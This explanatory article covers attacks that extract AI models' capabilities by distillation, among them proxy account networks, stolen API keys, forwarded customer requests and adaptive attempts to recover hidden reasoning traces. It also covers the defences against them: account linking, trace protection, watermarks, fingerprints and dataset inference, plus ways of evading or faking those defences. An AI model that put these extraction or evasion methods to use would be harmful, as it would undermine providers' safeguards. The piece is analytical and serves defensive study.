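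Seven months later the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, over 3.4 million to Zhipu (also Z.ai) in 17 days and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. It accuses MiniMax and SenseTime too, but gives no totals for them. The increase may partly reflect better detection, and the periods are too different to calculate a growth rate.

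OpenAI published its own case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Since the start of July, it had seen attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July.

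These figures show that a limit on each account would have done little in some of the campaigns. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3,000,000 | Over 3,500 | 1 | Under 860 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
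| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| Users behind the July spike at OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | Under 2 |

If each account had been limited to 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to reach its peak. The average account in the last three rows was far below that limit, though some accounts may have sent many more requests than others. Many ordinary people use a chatbot more than twice a day, so the number of requests per account doesn't distinguish the accounts in the July case from ordinary ones. These users were detected because thousands of them used the same pattern of request at the same time.

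The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA released an advisory that accuses AI companies based in China of distilling American companies' models on a large scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes.

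### Linking accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accuses went through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When the provider bans one account, the network replaces it.

Anthropic identifies accounts that belong together by looking for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. It also looks at the content of requests. A request for a careful data analysis is ordinary on its own, but it is unusual for hundreds of accounts to send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

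Identifying who controls the accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic says it compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure that carried them, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It says it used the request details to trace some activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched other details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

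Shared proxies complicate this. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two requests from the same account may therefore come from different companies.

Linking also produces false positives. Suppose the invented filter grows into a service with 100,000 accounts, of which one copier controls 1,000. A rule based on shared internet addresses flags 900 of the copier's accounts, but also 990 honest ones (1% of the total), such as those of small firms in the same office building. Only 48% of the flagged accounts are therefore hostile. If the company also requires a shared payment method before flagging an account, and this second test is independent of the first with the same error rates, 810 hostile and about ten honest accounts remain. In practice the tests won't be fully independent, because firms in one building may also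 buy through the same reseller.

The company can reduce the harm from mistakes by responding in stages. It can first make linked accounts share a query limit, which stops the copier from multiplying its allowance. A customer linked by mistake would still have some service and a reason to complain. The company can then ban accounts only after an analyst has examined them.

Bans also do little unless they reach the whole network. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of such campaigns with other providers. The number of banned accounts reflects the provider's effort but doesn't measure how much material the attackers still collect.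 Sharing also means that a customer wrongly flagged by one provider may have trouble with the others.

### Identity checks

A provider can link accounts more easily if it knows who owns them. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. It has also strengthened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these most often. As a result, students, researchers and small firms are more likely to face delays and to have to hand over identity documents that somebody could later steal.

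Checking everyone would be hard to justify for a mail filter with few serious copiers. If the check takes an honest customer ten minutes and 2% give up, checking 99,000 honest accounts would take 16,500 hours of customers' time and lose the company 1,980 customers. If the company checks only the 820 accounts left by the two linking tests, hardly any honest customers have to do it.

An identity check also can't stop someone who uses a real customer's account. Anthropic reports that proxy services use stolen API keys (the codes programs use to log in), and requests made with them appear to come from a customer that has already passed every check. It also says MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. In that case, correctly identifying the account's owner might still not reveal who benefits from the account.

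### Purchased conversation logs

Account controls cannot stop a developer from training on conversations that someone else has recorded. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on exchanges bought from data vendors. The original users were using Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which saved the exchanges and sold them. Because these users were doing their own work, neither the number nor the content of their requests would have seemed suspicious.

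According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained similar material by forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model. A provider may detect the proxy network that sends these requests, but the requests are otherwise genuine.

The invented company faces the same risk on a smaller scale. A customer that screens 5,000 messages a day collects 150,000 labelled messages a month using only queries it needs, and could sell them. The company can forbid this by contract and require resellers to delete their records. It would then have to prove a breach, perhaps by showing that a competitor's filter is a copy (discussed in the next section).

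Searching for extraction also intrudes on privacy. Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests describes video surveillance of an individual in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. The users who submitted this material apparently didn't know that it would reach Anthropic or that its investigators would examine it. Some customers insist that a provider keep no record of their requests. If the provider agrees, patterns will be much harder to recognise later.

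### What outsiders can verify

Most of the evidence for these campaigns is in the providers' own logs. Accounts that share a payment card and send synchronised requests are probably connected, but outsiders can't check that the accounts did either. They also can't check the request details that led Anthropic to particular companies.

Showing how the answers were used is even harder, because training takes place on the accused company's computers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't describe evidence that would let an outsider confirm this. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model improved. Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected were enough for a significant improvement. A large effect is therefore plausible, but that research didn't measure it in any of the accused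 companies' models.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI described the 16,000 requests in the July campaign as attempts that were not necessarily successful, and gave no success rate. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it. It didn't disclose how many of the 4,000 users were connected with Moonshot.

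Some of the accusations support each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot, and five of the six companies named in the agencies' advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report. The advisory also names StepFun, and Anthropic's report also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. But the providers share information with each other and with the government, so these findings may not be independent. The agencies' phrase "millions of interactions" is also too vague to check Anthropic's totals, which add up to about 190 million for the five companies for which it gives figures.

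Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. These interests are a reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence that the accusations are false.

Tom's Hardware reports that in July Moonshot publicly denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial settles little, since it came before both September reports and doesn't address their claims about accounts and forwarded requests. An independent auditor with access to the logs could at least check whether the accounts were linked and who ran them, but would also need the accused companies' records to determine what they trained on.

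### Protecting reasoning traces

A reasoning model's trace, the steps it writes before it answers, can contain useful information that the answer leaves out. Several providers therefore show users only a summary of the trace. Attackers have recovered or approximated some hidden reasoning from commercial models without breaking any encryption.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a test of the company's latest defences against automated attacks that adapted to the target's responses. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, six different models carried out the attacks.

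| What the attack tried to recover | Average success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Average success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind the answer to an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the answer to the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% makes large-scale collection much more expensive and much easier to notice. If every attempt had the average chance of success, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 18,500 attempts at the old rate and 5 million at the new one. But someone who keeps trying is still likely to succeed at least once. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 86%.

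The average may also hide large differences between methods of attack. If one method in 500 always worked and the others never did, the average would be 0.2%, but an attacker who found that method could use it until the provider noticed. OpenAI ran the test itself. It also changed both the model and the safeguards between the two versions, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

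OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 to refuse extraction attempts and uses classifiers to inspect its inputs and outputs. It also ties the model's hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a developer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a related restriction that stops new API accounts from changing the messages, instructions or tools that come before the model's reasoning.

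These restrictions are inconvenient for developers whose programs edit old messages for legitimate reasons. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder to supervise a model that carries out long tasks on its own. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to trace errors. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that a task is going wrong. Losing that warning is serious if the model can delete files or send payments before anyone sees the result.

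The benefit of keeping reasoning traces secret depends on how much they would add to a copy of the model, which OpenAI also studied. It trained two versions of the same student model on a more capable model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see.

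After this first round of training, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to OKDIARIO, the student with the exact traces still led when both could use the maximum amount of computation tested for their answers, but it fell behind the other student when they had less.

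OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support a modest version of that claim. Someone copying the model with a large computing budget would benefit from the exact reasoning traces, but the output visible to every user was enough to produce a competitive student model. The study was internal and covered one area of ability, so the results may differ for other tasks.

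The invented company faces the same choice if it shows customers why its reasoning model flagged a message. The full reasoning would help a copier more than a short explanation such as "the link leads to a site registered yesterday", which is probably all an honest customer needs.

### Answers that make poor training data

A provider can also show the reasoning but alter it so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* does this as the model generates text. The model normally has several plausible choices for the next token, and the method favours those that should harm a student trained on the text. It is also designed to keep the final answer correct.

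*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tested this on two sets of mathematics problems. At settings where the teacher solved as many problems with this method as with ordinary random sampling, students learned significantly less from the altered text. In an example one of the researchers gave in a talk about the work, the teacher solved 80% of the problems, students trained on ordinary text solved 62%, and those trained on altered text solved about 45%.

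That is a substantial loss, but we would need the student's accuracy before training to calculate what share of distillation's benefit it represents. A student that started at 40% would still have gained five points instead of 22, while one that started at 45% would have gained nothing.

The altered text is also strange in places. The same talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* mentions fragments of computer code in problems about schoolchildren's money. This would confuse honest users who read the reasoning to check an answer, and a copier could use such oddities to filter out the damaged examples. The speaker expected that people could get around the method this way. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Hiding in Plain Sight* by designing alterations with detectability in mind.

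Another option is to let the model finish its answer and then have a language model rewrite the reasoning. In published tests, this made the text much less useful for training, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Summarising the reasoning has a similar purpose, and Anthropic says that Claude now does this partly to make stolen transcripts less useful. Honest users know they are reading a summary, whereas secretly altered reasoning might lead them to trust an explanation that the provider has deliberately made worse.

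Unlike account controls, alterations to answers stay in the text when somebody sells it, so they could reduce the value of purchased logs. But they would also spoil the work of customers who have permission to distil, so a provider would have to identify those customers reliably and send them unaltered answers. Anyone who took over one of those customers' accounts would get the unaltered answers too.

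## Judging whether another model is a copy

Suppose a competitor launches a mail filter, and the invented company suspects that it was trained on labels a customer had collected and resold. The company can buy a subscription and submit messages, but it can't see the filter's parameters or training data. It also has to convince somebody who has no reason to trust either side. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a dispute as having an accuser, a suspect and a judge who can query the suspect's model.

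### Why similar answers prove little

Two good filters agree on most mail because both are usually right. In the invented audit, even a filter built without querying the original agreed with it on 99.86% of messages. Agreement on flagged messages was a better guide, but a competitor that bought its training data from the same supplier might reach 65% without copying, close to the best copy's 71%.

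Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. But two filters trained on the same supplier's data will learn the same labelling mistakes, and two filters adapted from the same public model will inherit its oddities. The company therefore needs to find behaviour that a copy would reproduce but a filter built independently from the same data and public model would not.

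### Watermarks

A watermark is a set of inputs to which the owner has deliberately attached wrong answers. A scheme called DAWN, which Liu and colleagues describe, plants them in a service's replies:

1. The service picks a small share of a client's queries and uses a secret key to choose a wrong label for each.
2. It returns the wrong labels and records the queries. Nearly identical queries get the same treatment, so a copier can't expose the trick by changing a message slightly and asking again.
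3. If the copier trains on the answers, the copy learns some of the wrong labels.
4. The owner submits the recorded queries to the suspect's model and counts how often the planted answer comes back.

If the invented company changed one answer in 1,000, a copier who sent 300,000 queries would receive 300 wrong labels. But an honest customer with 5,000 messages a day would also get five wrong answers a day, any of which could let a fraud through.

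The owner can instead train the mistakes into the model, which helps if somebody steals its parameters. But a copier who only sends queries may never trigger the mistakes. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, the model is also trained to output 1 whenever the second number is −1. A copier who asks only about numbers between 0 and 1 gets an accurate copy without the watermark.

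One way to make a watermark carry over to copies is to entangle it with the ordinary task. During training, an extra term in the loss encourages the network to represent watermarked and ordinary inputs in similar ways, so that the same neurons handle both. A copy that learns the task then tends to learn the watermark too. Across six tests on images and speech, copies gave the planted answer to 38% of watermarked inputs on average when the watermark was entangled, compared with 6% when it was conventional. These figures exclude matches that an unmarked model would also produce. The results for entangled watermarks ranged from 19% to 66%, and the original models lost an average of 0.81 percentage points of accuracy.

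Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, which accepts a 5% risk of accusing an innocent model. They also tried to remove the watermark by pruning neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, but getting the match rate below 20% lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Other removal methods may work better. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites later research in which attackers could remove every watermark tested without making the model much less useful.

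### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses mistakes that the model already makes, so the owner doesn't have to change the model or its answers. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) looks for altered inputs that fool the original and its copies but not other models:

1. The owner trains several copies on the original's answers, and several independent models on correct labels.
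2. A program alters inputs until the original and the copies make the same mistake while the independent models don't.
3. The owner submits these inputs to the suspect's model and counts the matching mistakes.

Liu and colleagues measured how well such methods distinguish copies from independent models. They made their copies by fine-tuning the original model on its own answers, and such copies are easier to recognise than ones trained from scratch.

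| Method | Photographs: highest match, independent models | Photographs: lowest match, copies | Faces: highest match, independent models | Faces: lowest match, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked answers (DAWN) | 1.0% | 76.0% | 7.0% | 45.0% |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8% | 64.0% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Fingerprints | 28.0% | 87.0% | 21.0% | 36.0% |

All three methods worked on the photographs, which had ten possible labels. The faces had only two, like the mail filter's messages. With two labels, the gap narrowed for fingerprints and disappeared for entangled watermarks. The invented company should therefore test any method on its own filter before relying on it.

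A copier can also use adversarial training, which trains the copy to resist altered inputs. The 2019 paper treats this as an attack designed specifically to stop the fingerprint from carrying over to the copy.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, start from the owner's private training data. A classifier tends to place its training examples far from its decision boundary, and a copy inherits some of this. The test has four steps:

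1. Take some private training examples and some public examples that the original never saw.
2. Add more and more random noise to each one until the suspect's label changes, and record how much it took. Repeat this in other random directions.
3. Turn these distances into a score, using a small program that learned from the original model to tell private examples from public ones.
4. Check whether the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the result is inconclusive.

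With ten private photographs from CIFAR-10, the p-value (the probability of a difference this large if the suspect had learned nothing from the private data) was about 10<sup>−27</sup> for a fine-tuned copy. It was about 10<sup>−5</sup> for a distilled copy, 10<sup>−4</sup> for a copy trained on the answers to queries, and 0.675 for an independent model. On a harder set with 100 categories, the p-value for copies trained on query answers was about 0.1, so ten examples weren't enough to show copying. The researchers expect further fine-tuning on different data to weaken the evidence.

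Szyller and colleagues found a serious flaw in the comparison with the independent model. That model had been trained on the same public images used to build the test, which made it unusually easy to identify as independent. They split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained the "victim" on one half and an independent model on the other. When they repeated the test, it wrongly identified the independent model as a copy, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−8</sup>. Using more private examples made this false result stronger.

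The test also failed to detect a model that Szyller and colleagues trained on the stolen images using adversarial training, though the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on the harder dataset.

They point out that two companies can have similar data because they bought it from the same vendor. The invented company needs to rule out that innocent explanation, so dataset inference seems a poor choice for it. Each test would also show private mail to a competitor.

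### How often a test accuses an innocent model

Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of models that aren't copies. If the company tests 500 such filters, it should expect about five false matches and has a 99% chance of getting at least one. If instead one of the 500 is a copy and the test catches 95% of copies, the company should expect about six matches, and each has only about a 16% chance of being the copy.

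The same match is much more convincing if the company already had good reason to suspect that particular filter. If the probability of copying was already 50% based on the company's logs and contracts, a match raises it to 99%. An accuser should therefore disclose how many models it tested and why it picked this one.

The company can reduce false matches by requiring more evidence. Suppose it submits 100 watermarked messages, and an innocent filter gives the planted answer to each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

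| Matches required | Risk of accusing one innocent filter | Expected false accusations among 500 | Chance of catching a copy that matches 18% of the time | Chance of catching a copy that matches 38% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.43% | 2.1 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 0.004% | 0.02 | 74% | Over 99.9% |

The company has to choose between 12 and 16 before it sees the suspect's answers. If the suspect scores 13 and the company then decides that 12 is enough, neither row gives the real risk of a false accusation. Trying several methods and reporting only the one that matched causes the same problem. Five independent tests, each with a 1% error rate, have a 4.9% chance of at least one false match.

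Testing independent control models shows whether the assumed 5% is realistic. If honest filters give the planted answer 15% of the time, a limit of 12 would wrongly flag about 84% of them. The controls should resemble the suspect as closely as possible, so some should learn from the same supplier's data or start from the same public model. A few controls can reveal a bad test but can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If the test flags none of 20 controls, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. It would have to flag none of about 300 to lower that upper bound to 1%.

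### False ownership claims

Liu and colleagues show that a dishonest accuser can also make an innocent model look like a copy. The accuser alters inputs so that they fool most models trained for the same task, then submits them as its own watermark or fingerprint. The innocent model makes the expected mistakes on these inputs, which seems to show that it was copied. The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's but no access to the suspect's model, and can prepare the claim before that model exists.

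Their procedure already required the accuser to publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the model, inputs and answers without revealing them. This prevents the accuser from choosing the evidence after seeing the suspect's model, but not from preparing bad evidence in advance.

With a threshold halfway between typical independent models and typical copies, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested. On the photographs, an independent model matched 94% of a false fingerprint, a higher share than the least similar real copy matched of a genuine fingerprint. False ownership claims, made only as an experiment, also succeeded against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, which matched about 68% of the planted answers on faces.

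Stricter thresholds helped in some cases. Requiring a match at least as strong as that of the least similar copy stopped the false claim against DAWN on the photographs, but it would also make it easier for real copies to escape detection.

A better defence is for the judge to train independent models and test the accuser's inputs on them. If these models also appear to be copies, the evidence does not show that the accused model is one. The accuser might learn how the judge's models behave through repeated disputes, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or making them expensive. For fingerprints, the judge can also generate the inputs, which leaves the accuser less to manipulate. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods and proposes targeted fingerprints that should resist false claims.

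### Tracing distillation in language models

Language models make comparisons harder because many have learned from each other's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to remove this shared background by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measure how much better the later version predicts the teacher's answers. If ℓ is the average prediction loss per token, the score is

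$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{suspect}}$$

Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A is the more likely teacher because its score, the drop in loss, is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for B. The suspect still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes simple text.

In controlled tests, the method ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students. Scoring by the suspect's loss alone never ranked the true teacher first for students of two of the three teachers. Deciding whether any distillation took place was harder, because the highest score had to exceed the second-highest by more than a threshold on two sets of prompts.

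| Test | Students detected | False detections with the true teacher removed from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set using other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Threshold set without the teacher in question | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The false-detection rate depends on whether the threshold was set using examples from the right teacher. Six of the seven students of one teacher, a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning, went undetected.

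The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model, which most commercial services don't provide. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they no longer identified it as the teacher of any of its students. A provider can test with its own model's hidden reasoning, but an outside auditor might not have it.

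A match is weak evidence of how much a developer copied. In one experiment, the method could identify each of three teachers after the student learned from just 32 examples. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also found signs that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, learned from DeepSeek-R1. They call this finding preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

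Watermarking requires less knowledge of the suspect model's history, but the watermark must be in the answers before anyone collects them. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose tokens that should make a student model easier to recognise, and report stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) plant a watermark while rewriting a model's reasoning. They claim "essentially no false alarms", though this still needs testing on many independent models.

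Rawat and colleagues cite research in which further training often weakened or removed these marks. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests whether they can still be detected after continued training. An older method had an unrealistic advantage because it checked for the watermark in the text the copier had used for distillation.

Dataset inference has versions for language models too. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) relies on a trusted arbiter who can see more of the suspect's output than an ordinary user. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) works without that access, but doesn't cover developers who trained on less than half of the disputed samples.

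### Contract, trade secret and copyright

Even a perfect test would show only that one model learned from another's answers. A court also has to decide whether that was unlawful, and the accuser may have to show who collected the answers and what harm it suffered.

The invented company's most direct route is a contract claim, if its terms forbid customers to train models on the filter's labels. If the company plants different wrong answers for each customer, it can also use the matches to tell whose labels reached the competitor. But a competitor that bought the labels from a customer may never have accepted the contract, so the claim might succeed only against that customer.

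AI providers' statements that distillation breached their terms are allegations. An admission is stronger evidence, but it isn't a ruling. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk made this admission while testifying at a trial over his own claims about OpenAI's mission and non-profit status. The jury found that he had brought those claims too late, and its verdict didn't decide whether the distillation was lawful.

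To claim a trade secret, an owner has to show reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains how a federal court in California applied that rule in January 2026 when it dismissed the claim of a user who had developed ideas in a public AI tool. She had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve copying a model, but it suggests the invented company would have trouble calling its labels secret if it sells them to customers without a confidentiality clause.

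In June 2026 another federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI, and Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that xAI can't file it again. The case was about former employees, not queries to a model. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those employees. A model owner that suspects copying may face a similar problem if it can show that information left the company but not that the competitor knew where it came from.

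The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a copyright dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court expressly said this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI lawsuits. Treating the ruling as a decision on distillation would be risky. Copyright also seems a weak basis for the invented company's claim, because a label such as "malicious" contains hardly any original expression.

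The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 doesn't settle the legal question either, because a court would still have to examine the evidence and hear the accused companies' defence.
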